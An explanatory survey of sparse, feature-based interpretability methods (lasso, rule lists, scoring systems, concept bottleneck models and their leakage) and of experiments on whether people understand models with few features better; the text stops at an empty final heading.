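# Sparse, feature-based explanations of learned models: whether they are readable, faithful and predictive on new inputs

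## What does it mean to explain a model by a few features?

A learned model is a mathematical function with internal numbers, called parameters, that a computer adjusts during training until the function's outputs fit a collection of examples. Such models estimate house prices, score patients for their risk of a stroke and continue pieces of text. Interpretability is the field that tries to make how these models work understandable to people, and one of its most common strategies is to explain what a model does by a few features. A feature is a property of the input that a model may represent and use, such as the floor area of a flat or whether a word is inside quotation marks. A model, or an explanation of one, is sparse if few of its parts are non-zero.

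A simple model might estimate the price of a flat, in euros, as 50,000 plus 2,000 for every square metre of floor area minus 1,000 for every year of the building's age. For 80 square metres in a ten-year-old building, that makes 50,000 + 160,000 − 10,000, or 200,000. Anyone can check this sum and see that ten extra square metres add 20,000 whatever the building's age. If the same kind of model had 2,000 features, each with its own weight (the number that multiplies it), calculating one prediction by hand would take almost three hours at five seconds a feature, and the person doing it would still have little idea how the model behaves in general. Fitting methods such as the lasso, which pushes most weights to exactly zero, can shrink the sum to perhaps five terms. L0 is the number of non-zero entries in a list of numbers, so the L0 of that smaller model's weights is five.

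The short sum has a property that the long one lacks, which Lipton (2016) calls simulatability in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. A person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation behind a prediction. The word now also applies to explanations, which are simulatable to the degree that they let a person predict the model's output. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective but thinks human capacity is so limited that the ambiguity might span only several orders of magnitude, and concludes that no family of models is interpretable in itself. A linear model with thousands of inputs, an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. For trees, it also matters whether size means the whole tree or the path to one prediction. A full tree with 20 levels of yes-or-no questions has about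 a million end points, too many for a person to survey, but any single prediction takes only 20 answers.

*Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of a model that is easy to follow. It predicts stroke risk and was built from the records of 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The model is a list of seven if-then statements, which a doctor reads from the top until one fits. A patient over 60 with paralysis on one side of the body has a 58.9% risk of a stroke within a year; a patient who matches none of the first five statements and is 70 or younger has a 4.6% risk. The list is about as accurate as competing models. Murdoch and colleagues still call simulatability, a person's ability to work through a model's whole decision process, a very strong constraint, which a model can generally meet only when it has few features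 and the underlying relationship is simple.

How few is a matter for experiment. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, appeals to the old rule that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two, and adds that sparsity helps in some domains and not in others. Long lists have a more mundane cost too. COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in parole and bail decisions, needs more than 130 entries per person. If clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, Rudin points out, more than half the forms will contain an error. (With exactly 130 independent entries the share is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.)

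Lipton separates simulatability from decomposability, which requires only that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive meaning. The price model with 2,000 features can be decomposable if every feature has a plain name, even though nobody can run it by hand. Lipton also lists algorithmic transparency, which concerns the training procedure. We can prove that training a linear model reaches a unique solution, but we have no such proof for deep networks. Decomposability is the easiest of the three to misread, because a weight listed beside a feature's name looks like a fact about that feature alone. Lipton notes that in a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Murdoch and colleagues add that nobody should interpret the weights if small changes to the data change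 which features are selected.

### Where the sparsity sits

So far the features have been inputs that a person chose and named. Neural networks complicate this by computing further quantities of their own between input and output. A network passes its input through a series of layers, each made up of units, or neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns every negative total into zero.

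The resulting number is the neuron's activation. Weights stay fixed after training, while activations vary with the input and, in a language model, with the position in the text. Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, describes the internal state of such a model as a long list of numbers "without a clear meaning".

Sparsity can therefore sit in three different places:

- **Input features.** The model's output depends on few properties of the input, as in the price formula.
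- **Active internal features.** On any one input, few internal units are non-zero, though a different few may be active on the next input.
- **Weights.** Most connections between units are zero, for every input alike.

*Sparsity in Deep Learning* (Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of sparsity by whether the pattern of zeros changes from example to example. A model can be sparse in one way and not in others. For example, a network with two inputs can have a million weights. If a language model has 10,000 internal features and 20 are active at any one word, the explanation of that word is a list of 20 items, but a reader who wants to follow the model across a whole library needs all 10,000 definitions. In the sparsest models trained for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), about one in 1,000 weights and one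 in four activations are non-zero.

Most engineers who remove weights from networks want the networks to run faster and use less memory, not to be easier to understand. Hoefler and colleagues found that the methods then available could cut a model to between a tenth and a hundredth of its size without significant loss of accuracy. They left open whether this makes models with millions or billions of parameters easier to interpret.

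It also matters whether the model itself is sparse or only a description of it is. The seven stroke rules are the whole model. Most large networks are dense, meaning that nearly all their weights are non-zero, so a short account of such a network is a separate object that may not match it. The account may be a surrogate, a simpler model that someone fits to imitate the network and then reads in its place. It may also come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first one's activations from a few active units out of a large set.

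Rudin objects to such descriptions partly on logical grounds. A description simpler than its model must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model perfectly, it could replace the model. More troubling, a description can get nearly all the outputs right from the wrong features. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Race correlates with both in the data Rudin has worked with, so a description based on race could reproduce the predictions fairly well while being wrong about what the model computes.

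This is a good argument for sparse models where they work, but it does not establish which models are inherently interpretable. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that a claim of inherent interpretability needs checking like any other. Their example is attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs some words more heavily than others. Several researchers had taken attention weights to be explanations by design, but later work cast doubt on whether the weights reflect the model's reasoning.

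### Short lists of unreadable things

A list of five features explains nothing to a reader who cannot tell what the features are. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, illustrate this with an imaginary model that predicts a car's top speed. Horsepower is a good feature for it. A column named "x12", produced by an earlier processing step, also works for the model because it has the right format and correlates with speed, but it means nothing to a person.

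Their taxonomy divides "interpretable feature" into properties that a feature can have or lack independently. A readable feature uses no codes unfamiliar to its audience. A human-worded feature uses the phrasing people would choose themselves, such as "gender: female" rather than "gender is female: TRUE". An understandable feature refers to something people can reason about, which log(humidity) does not, although every symbol in it is readable. A meaningful feature is one that users have reason to connect with the outcome. A trackable feature can be traced back to the raw data, and a simulatable one (here the word applies to the feature, not the model) can be recomputed by the user. "Total miles travelled per year" is simulatable, but "yearly miles travelled" is not, because it could mean an average, a trend or something else.

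These distinctions matter in practice. Zytek and colleagues worked with social workers who decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate, with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. The score came from a lasso regression, one of the simplest types of model, with more than 400 features, all written by people in ordinary language. Even so, the features, rather than the model or the style of explanation, caused most of the confusion and distrust. For example, a feature recording that both parents' birth dates were missing is easy to understand, but it was meaningless to one user, who could not see why it should lower a child's risk.

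The group draws its evidence from its own projects in five fields and calls its taxonomy partial. But it identifies a conflict that recurs with neural networks. Transformations that help a model predict, such as rescaling every number to a common range, often make its features harder to read.

### Readable, used, predictive

People who explain a model with a short list of features tend to claim that a person can understand the list, that the model uses those features, and that someone who knows them can predict what the model does on new inputs. All three claims are true of the price formula, because it is readable, it is the computation itself, and it gives an output for any flat. When the model is dense and the explanation is a separate description, some of these claims can be true while others are false, so each needs its own test.

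An explanation is faithful if it describes the computation the model performs, so a feature-based explanation is faithful only if the model uses those features. Jacovi and Goldberg contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They argue that asking people to rate explanations measures only plausibility, because anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with its help, because the nicer-looking explanations accompany the correct answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

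Most definitions of faithfulness have stayed at this informal level. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) replaces them with two checkable conditions. The first, agreement, requires that an explanation's feature scores predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes when someone intervenes on those features. If the explanation of the 200,000-euro flat assigns −10,000 to the building's age, then setting the age to zero should raise the estimate by 10,000, and it does. The second, validity, requires that training has covered altered states of the kind the test creates. Otherwise the test may measure only how the model reacts to states absent from its training. Jacovi and Goldberg would add that faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation simpler than its model will fail on some inputs, so the practical question is which tasks and regions of the input space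 it is faithful enough for.

New inputs can be in-distribution, meaning they resemble the training data, or out-of-distribution, meaning they differ from it in some systematic way. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines test data as out-of-distribution when the joint distribution of inputs X and correct answers Y has changed between training and test. If only the inputs change, and P(Y|X), the relation between input and answer, stays the same, the change is called covariate shift. This happens when a model trained to price city flats of 30 to 120 square metres is given a flat of 300, provided that a square metre is still worth the same. If the market collapses instead, the flats stay the same but their correct prices change.

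A model can perform badly out of distribution and still behave predictably there. For a 20-square-metre hut that is 200 years old, the price formula gives 50,000 + 40,000 − 200,000, or minus 110,000 euros. That price is absurd, but anyone who had read the formula could have predicted it.

Lipton and Murdoch et al. both discuss a medical case with the same structure and higher stakes. A model trained on 14,199 pneumonia patients associated asthma with a lower risk of death. This was correct in the data because hospitals had treated patients with asthma aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed care, those patients would have lost the treatment that lowered their risk. Asthma was a spurious feature, meaning one that correlates with the right answer in the training data but not in general. Researchers found the rule and could see where it would fail because the model's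 form let them inspect the effect of each feature separately.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) compares six imaginary self-driving systems that all succeed 62.5% of the time. One fails on winding roads and another in fog, so a passenger can know when to take the wheel. The failures of two others follow no simple pattern, which makes the same average much less useful. A record of past successes and failures may be enough for this kind of prediction, without looking inside the system. The claim about features is that knowing what a model represents or computes lets one predict its behaviour where no such record exists. This claim is narrower and harder to establish. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs",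 or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it.

A faithful explanation may not predict a model's behavior on new inputs, and an explanation that predicts well may not be faithful. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that supports the second point. The researchers trained 270 small networks to classify strings of parentheses, using only strings on which two rules agree. One rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the other requires the parentheses to nest properly. The string ")(" satisfies the counting rule but breaks the nesting rule. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training, but on strings like ")(" some followed one rule and some the other. Certain attention patterns, measured on ordinary strings alone, indicated which networks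 would follow the nesting rule. But when the researchers disabled the components that produced those patterns, they found that some of the components had been working against the nesting rule.

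## How can a model be built to rely on only a few readable features?

Ordinary linear regression picks the weights that make the squared differences between predictions and correct answers as small as possible. Given 2,000 features, it will almost always use all 2,000, because even an irrelevant feature happens to match some of the noise in the data. The lasso discourages this by charging for weight. It chooses the weights β that minimise

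½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ xᵢⱼβⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

where xᵢⱼ is the value of feature j in example i and yᵢ is the correct answer. Everything before the plus sign is error. The rest is the penalty, and the analyst chooses λ, the price of one unit of weight. Charging a flat fee for every non-zero weight would be a more direct way to get a short list, but in the worst case a computer would then have to compare every subset of features, and 2,000 features have 2²⁰⁰⁰ subsets. *Thresholding-based Iterative Selection Procedures for Model Selection and Shrinkage* (2008) describes the sum of absolute values as the best convex approximation to that count. A convex function has no false bottoms, so a computer can find its minimum by going downhill.

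### Why weights reach exactly zero

The lasso's effect is easiest to see when the features are orthonormal, meaning that they don't overlap and share a common scale. The lasso then chooses each weight separately. If ordinary regression would give a feature the weight b, the lasso gives it the weight β that minimises ½(b − β)² + λ|β|.

Suppose β starts at zero and moves a tiny distance t towards b. The error falls by about |b|t and the penalty rises by λt. If |b| is no larger than λ, the move doesn't lower their sum, so the weight stays at exactly zero. If |b| is larger, the weight grows until the error is falling only as fast as the penalty is rising, which happens at a distance λ short of b. Statisticians call this rule soft thresholding, and *Discussion of "Least angle regression" by Efron et al* (2004) derives it for the same orthogonal case.

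A penalty on squared weights, known as ridge regression, shrinks weights without removing any. With a penalty of ½λβ², moving a weight a tiny distance t from zero adds only ½λt² to the penalty. This is negligible beside the improvement in fit, |b|t, so some movement always lowers the total. Ridge divides every weight by 1 + λ.

| Unpenalised weight | Lasso, λ = 0.5 | Lasso, λ = 1 | Ridge, λ = 1 |
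|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| −0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |

The lasso also shrinks the weights it keeps. The 2.0 in the table, for example, underestimates the effect by a third. Analysts who care about the size of an effect often refit the model on only the surviving features, without a penalty.

The lasso's short list of features becomes less trustworthy when features overlap, as they do in real data. Suppose a data set contains floor area twice, from two surveyors whose measurements agree exactly, and the price model needs a total weight of 2 on floor area. The splits (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all give the same predictions and the same penalty, so the lasso's objective does not favor any of them. If the measurements differ slightly, a few chance errors determine which surveyor's column gets the weight. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) proves a version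 of this, showing that the lasso tends to pick one feature from a highly correlated group nearly at random. Once that feature is in the model, it accounts for most of what the others could have explained.

A common safeguard is to rerun the lasso on many random subsets of the data and rank features by how often it selects them. Duplicate features distort this ranking too, because the selections are divided among the copies. Two copies of an important feature might each appear in half the runs, while a weaker feature without a copy appears in 80% of them and ranks higher.

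The elastic net mixes the two penalties, replacing the lasso's with

λ [α Σⱼ |βⱼ| + ½(1 − α) Σⱼ βⱼ²]

where α runs from 0 (ridge) to 1 (lasso). The squared part breaks the tie between the surveyors. Half the sum of squares is 2 for the split (2, 0) but only 1 for (1, 1), so identical features share the weight equally. The absolute-value part still sets weak weights to zero. The price is a longer list and, as *An Exploratory Analysis of Biased Learners in Soft-Sensing Frames* (2019) points out, a second setting to tune.

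A lasso model uses exactly the features it selects, but if it leaves a feature out, that is poor evidence that the feature is unrelated to the outcome.

### Points, rules and curves

Scoring systems allow only small whole numbers as weights, so that a person can add up points at a bedside or in a courtroom, where a weight like 0.3127 is hard to use. Criminologists wrote such scores by hand as early as 1928. Rudin shows a modern one that the RiskSLIM algorithm produced from data. It has five yes-or-no items about age and earlier arrests, each worth one point or minus one. A total of −1 means an 11.9% risk of arrest within three years of release, a total of 1 means 50%, and a total of 4 means 95.3%.

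RiskSLIM searches combinations of whole-number weights directly, which is a much harder computation than rounding an ordinary model's weights. Rounding works badly because, for example, four weights of 0.4 all round to zero, although together they add 1.6.

Rule lists do without arithmetic. The following list, again from Rudin, is a complete model for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years:

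1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The algorithm behind it, CORELS, minimises the share of training cases the list misclassifies plus λ times the number of rules. At λ = 0.01, CORELS keeps a rule only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list had true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS, the proprietary score with more than 130 entries. People can also object to the list in a way they can't with COMPAS, because anyone can see that the list predicts arrest for every 19-year-old man, including those with no record.

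CORELS proved in under a minute that no other rule list does better on its objective. Older methods add one condition at a time and never revise earlier choices, and Rudin says they might use 200 conditions where five would be as accurate. When such a method fails to find a good short model, nobody can tell whether it missed one or none exists.

Sparse additive models are more flexible because they give each feature a curve instead of a fixed weight. The prediction is the sum of the curves' heights, f₁(floor area) + f₂(age) + … The curve for age could fall for 60 years and then rise because buyers like old buildings, a pattern that no single weight can express. A penalty on whole curves removes most features, and a reader can inspect the few that remain as separate graphs. A purely additive model cannot express an interaction, such as a lift that adds value only on high floors, unless the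 analyst includes a term for that pair of features.

### Networks that have to go through named concepts

All these methods assume that the columns of the table already mean something. In a photograph the input features are pixels, and even a short rule list about individual pixels would be useless. Concept bottleneck models address this by using a network to compute meaningful columns from the input.

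*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) tests the idea on knee x-rays and bird photographs. For the x-rays, one network scores ten features that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. A second, smaller network predicts the severity of arthritis from those ten scores alone. The bird model identifies which of 200 species is in a photograph from 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the wings are a particular colour. Training requires examples labelled with both the correct answer and the correct concepts, and this labelling is the main expense.

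The two stages can be trained separately or together. Joint training minimises the error on the answer plus a chosen multiple of the error on the concepts.

| Training | What the second stage learns from | X-ray error (grades run from 0 to 3) | Bird species wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | True concepts | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | The finished first stage's scores | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | The first stage's scores, as both learn | 0.418 | 19.9% |
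| Standard network | No concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

This design is attractive because a person can correct the model's concept scores. If a radiologist sees that the model has scored an artefact as a bone spur, they can overwrite that score, and the second stage recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted scores with true values from the data set. Correcting two concepts per x-ray cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. These corrections were idealised, since real radiologists also make mistakes. Swelling may also help a model predict arthritis without causing it, so overwriting a swelling score shows how the model's prediction changes, not what would happen to the patient if the swelling changed.

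A joint model trained with very little weight on the concepts performed slightly worse when Koh and colleagues replaced its concept scores with the true values.

### Leakage

A model can get worse in this way if its scores carry more information than their names suggest, a problem researchers call leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit images and trained a bottleneck with two concepts, "is it a 4?" and "is it a 5?". The second stage had to say whether the digit was odd or even. The true answer to both concept questions was always no, so the concepts were worthless for the task and accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

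The first stage had not adapted to the task either, because its training ended before the odd-even task was introduced. Its score is a continuous measure of how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and that distance varies with the general shape of the digit. The second stage learned to use this variation to tell odd from even. A reader of this model's explanations would conclude that resemblance to a 4 is evidence about parity, when the named concept has no bearing on it.

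Leakage gets worse when a needed concept is missing. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the correct answer was yes if at least two of three independent properties held, but the bottleneck had slots for only two of them. With the true values of those two, a model can reach an AUC of 0.875 (the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one). The bottleneck reached 0.999, so its two scores must have carried information about the third property. An extra unlabelled slot didn't fix this, because the missing property didn't reliably end up there.

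Ordinary accuracy figures cannot reveal the problem. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compared two models on a synthetic task. Their concept accuracies were 99.3% and 99.5%, and their task accuracies 99.0% and 99.1%. After correction of every concept, one did as well as a second stage trained on true concepts, and the other fell 30 percentage points short. Parisini and colleagues therefore measure leakage directly, as the information a predicted concept carries about the answer minus the information the true concept carries:

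leakage of concept i = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

Here ĉᵢ is the predicted concept, cᵢ is the true concept and y is the answer. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the answer. Stronger training on the concepts reduced the leakage but never brought it to zero in models that pass graded scores forward.

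One fix for leakage is to round every score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the second stage. By Parisini and colleagues' definition, a model with rounded scores and separately trained stages cannot leak. Mahinpei and colleagues are less sure, because they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can jointly carry a surprising amount of information about an image. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs and found that graded scores leak more than rounded ones, but that models with rounded scores are harder to train and often less accurate.

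Other repairs change the bottleneck. In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) have one model describe the image in words and train a classifier on the description alone. They call this leakage-free by construction. It does remove the numerical side channel, but a caption could still mention the background or use a phrase that happens to go with one class. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) models how concepts depend on each other. It tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that they carry no information, and retraining. Any accuracy above chance must then come from leakage. The new design showed no leakage, while an older one that learns without human concept labels leaked strongly.

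A low leakage score can also mean that a model does not use its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in four designs, each trained once. The standard bottleneck scored 0.052, the two more elaborate versions about 0.1, and a design called ECBM only 0.002. ECBM scored so low because it predicts the answer from the image without using its concepts.

### Bottlenecks in language models

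Concepts are easier to obtain for text, because a language model can propose and score them. In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025), a language model rates how well each adjective in a set fits a post, and a classifier uses those ratings to recognise hate speech and replies that counter it. *Concept Layers* (2025) inserts layers of named concepts into an existing language model. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) also works at several layers but lets the model learn its own concept dimensions. This reduces the labelling needed, but the concepts no longer have names fixed in advance.

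Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs describes in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, is a much larger model, with eight billion parameters, that generates text. Just before it chooses a word, it splits its internal state into three parts: a weighted sum of more than 33,000 named concepts, a weighted sum of a far larger set of unnamed ones, and a remainder. The score of each candidate word is exactly the sum of what the three parts contribute. The parts would add up even if the concepts were nonsense, because the remainder is by definition whatever the concepts leave over. Nothing in the finished model prevents information from bypassing the concepts.

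The important questions are therefore how much of a prediction goes through the concepts and whether the concepts mean what their names say. Guide Labs trains for both. It randomly deletes the remainder during training so that the model learns not to rely on it. To reduce leakage, it replaces the predicted named concepts with the true ones, always at first and less often later. In the finished model, concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions, but this figure combines named and unnamed concepts, so we can't tell from it how much of a prediction a person could read. A further penalty keeps the named and unnamed parts uncorrelated. Mahinpei and colleagues had shown for images that uncorrelated parts can still share information, but Guide Labs replies that correlation is what matters here because the last step only adds the parts up.

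An independent test of correcting Steerling-8B went badly. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave the model short medical cases, including 132 dangerous ones written by a physician. It missed 85 of those. They then changed the 20 concepts most associated with each type of danger. In their main result, this fixed 17 of the 85 misses but broke 25 of the 47 correct detections. Changing random concepts instead fixed 26 and broke 29, and the difference between the two could easily be chance. Surprisingly, the 17 fixes came from setting the danger-related concepts to *zero*, which looks more like disrupting the model than correcting it. This test was harder than the x-ray test because Basu and colleagues picked concepts by statistical association and had no true values to fill in. Still, it suggests that changing a named concept won't necessarily have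 the effect its name implies.

### Is there a price in accuracy?

Rudin favors models like the arrest list partly because explanations of black boxes are unreliable, but also argues that simple models are often just as accurate when data come as tables of meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on any fixed version of the data. Performance improved more when the researchers read the models, noticed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and tried again. Rudin had not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, and suggests that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy one if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Interpretable models take more computation and more expert time, Rudin admits, but Rudin thinks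 the extra effort is worthwhile to avoid a flawed decision.

The figures above partly support the standard reply that images and text are different. In the bird experiment, every bottleneck performed worse than the standard network. The joint version came closest, but its training gave the concepts little importance. Parisini and colleagues found the most leakage under that condition, so some of the joint version's accuracy may come from information that its concept names don't describe. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes such losses to strict bottlenecks discarding whatever their lists of concepts don't cover. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that models with a route around the concepts can lose much of their accuracy when that route is closed.

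Rudin maintains that some forms of interpretability don't reduce performance, even in vision, and the loss is certainly not always large. The x-ray bottlenecks slightly outperformed the standard network. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, made only the last layer of an image classifier sparse, which reduced accuracy from 74.0% to 72.2%. Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models, but those models used 2 to 16 times as much computation, so its concepts may account for only part of the gap. Training language models with few connections is another attempt to build in readability.

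Much of this disagreement depends on how many good models a problem has. If the best model in some class has an error of 10%, we can collect all the models with an error of at most 11%. Statisticians call this the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) explains why a large set supports Rudin's position. If every complex model in the class has a simple one nearby, then the more separate regions of good models there are, the more simple models fall inside them. On this account, a problem with a large Rashomon set probably has an accurate simple model, even if nobody has found it yet.

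Rudin's later essay *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) attributes large Rashomon sets (many models that perform about equally well) to noise. For example, whether someone will be arrested again depends on many things that no database records, so many models predict it about equally well and none predicts it very well. Rudin concedes that problems with little noise may not have as many equally good models. People can usually agree on what a photograph shows, so the argument gives much less reason to expect a short, accurate rule for recognizing images.

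The existence of many near-equally accurate models also limits what anyone can learn from a readable one. *Can we Agree?* (2023) stresses that such models may base their predictions on different features, much as the lasso could have picked either surveyor's column. If a hospital replaces a complex network with an equally accurate rule list, its doctors can read the new model, but the list is no evidence of which features the old network used or which ones matter to the disease.

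## Do people understand models with fewer features better?

The case for models with few features is partly a claim about people, so it needs experiments on people. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018) ran four preregistered experiments with a total of 3,800 participants recruited online. Participants used a linear model to help them estimate the selling prices of flats on New York's Upper West Side.

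Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat and, for the ordinary flats, the same predicted price. Some were told that the model used two features, bathrooms and floor area, and others that it used all eight. Half of each group saw the model's weights. The two-feature model priced a flat at $350,000 per bathroom plus $1,000 per square foot, minus $260,000. The eight-feature model kept these three numbers and added six more terms. The researchers chose ordinary flats on which the two models agreed to the nearest $100,000, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the model was presented rather than how good it was.

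In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten flats. They then guessed what the model would predict for ten more, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The average flat cost $1.2 million. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report these averages:

| Model as people saw it | Error in guessing the model's price | Distance of own estimate from the model's | Error of own estimate |
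|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible weights | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, visible weights | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, hidden weights | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, hidden weights | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

The two-feature model with a visible formula was by far the easiest to simulate. But people who saw all eight weights guessed the model's predicted price less accurately than people who saw none.

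Simulating the model better did not change how people used its predictions. The researchers had expected people to follow the visible two-feature model more closely than the hidden eight-feature one, but on average people followed it slightly less closely, by $4,000. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000. Following the model would have helped, because it was better at the task than the participants were. The model's average error works out at about $180,000, based on the flats listed in an earlier version of the paper.

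A second experiment, with 750 new people and all prices divided by ten, gave almost the same results. In a third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw a model and then had a chance to revise. They moved their estimates no further towards the visible two-feature model than towards the hidden eight-feature one.

### Counting the steps

The eight-feature formula may be harder simply because it takes more steps. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested this idea by counting the operations a model performs on an input. In a decision tree, each branch takes about three operations: look up a value, check whether the path ends here, and compare. One of their trees takes 17 operations to reach an answer five levels down and 32 to reach one ten levels down.

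They gave 1,000 people three small models trained on invented data with two to five input features. One was a decision tree and another a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. The last was a neural network with a single hidden layer of three neurons. For the regression and the network, a worksheet led people through the arithmetic. After working out the model's yes-or-no answer, they had to say what it would be if one input changed slightly, this time without blanks to fill in. These are the results for the 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had tried:

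| Model | Original input right | Changed input right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing gives 50% on either question, so people could do the network's calculation somewhat better than chance but could not reliably predict the effect of a small change. The second question is the better test of understanding, because anyone who can multiply and add can do the calculation without any idea of how the model behaves.

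People took longer when a model required more operations, and some needed over half an hour for a network. Decision trees were the only models for which accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose. The operation counts for regressions and networks don't overlap, so we can't tell from this experiment whether networks were harder because they required more operations or because of their form. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle beyond about 100 operations. They also summarise six earlier experiments, with 900 participants, in which more complicated sets of if-then rules slowed people down but did not significantly affect accuracy.

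### When a network supplies the features

People already understand a feature like bathrooms, but they have to work out what a network's own features mean. Wong and colleagues tested whether giving their photograph classifier a sparse last layer made it easier to understand.

The classifier sorts photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, into 1,000 classes. Its last layer is a linear model that scores each class by weighting 2,048 features from earlier layers. Wong and colleagues refitted this layer with the elastic net, which produced many versions of differing sparsity. They chose the sparsest version within 5% of the best accuracy, which kept only 20 to 30 features per class.

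Wong and colleagues tested whether reading the layer's largest weights could replace refitting it. They measured accuracy with only the most heavily weighted features (ten for images, five for text), and then with only the others.

| Task | Dense: all | Dense: top only | Dense: rest only | Sparse: all | Sparse: top only | Sparse: rest only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
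| Ten kinds of scene | 83.3% | 83.6% | 81.2% | 77.4% | 77.4% | 10.0% |
| Positive or negative sentence | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% | 90.4% | 90.4% | 50.9% |
| Toxic comment or not | 83.3% | 55.4% | 57.9% | 82.5% | 82.3% | 50.0% |

The results are most striking for classifying sentences as positive or negative. With only the dense layer's top five features, the classifier does barely better than guessing, and it does almost as well without them as with them, so an explanation based on those five would describe features it can do without. In the sparse version, five features are enough. Classifying the ten kinds of scene is an exception, because ten features of the dense layer were already enough and refitting lowered the score by about six points.

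Wong and colleagues tested whether people understand a model better when its last layer is sparse rather than dense. They showed annotators pictures of five features that the layer used for a class, with their weights, but didn't name the class. Annotators then chose which of three photographs fitted best. The correct answer was the photograph to which the model gave the highest probability for that class. Annotators chose correctly 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the dense one, where guessing gives 33%. The results held whether or not the correct photograph belonged to the class, so annotators weren't succeeding just by recognising objects.

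Part of this gap exists simply because the sparse layer uses fewer features. Five features are between a sixth and a quarter of what it uses for a class, but a tiny fraction of the dense layer's 2,048. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether the remaining features are more readable or merely fewer. Wong and colleagues also note that pictures like these are often hard to make sense of for ordinary networks, so the examples in their main text come from networks trained to resist small malicious changes to their inputs.

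### Do short explanations help?

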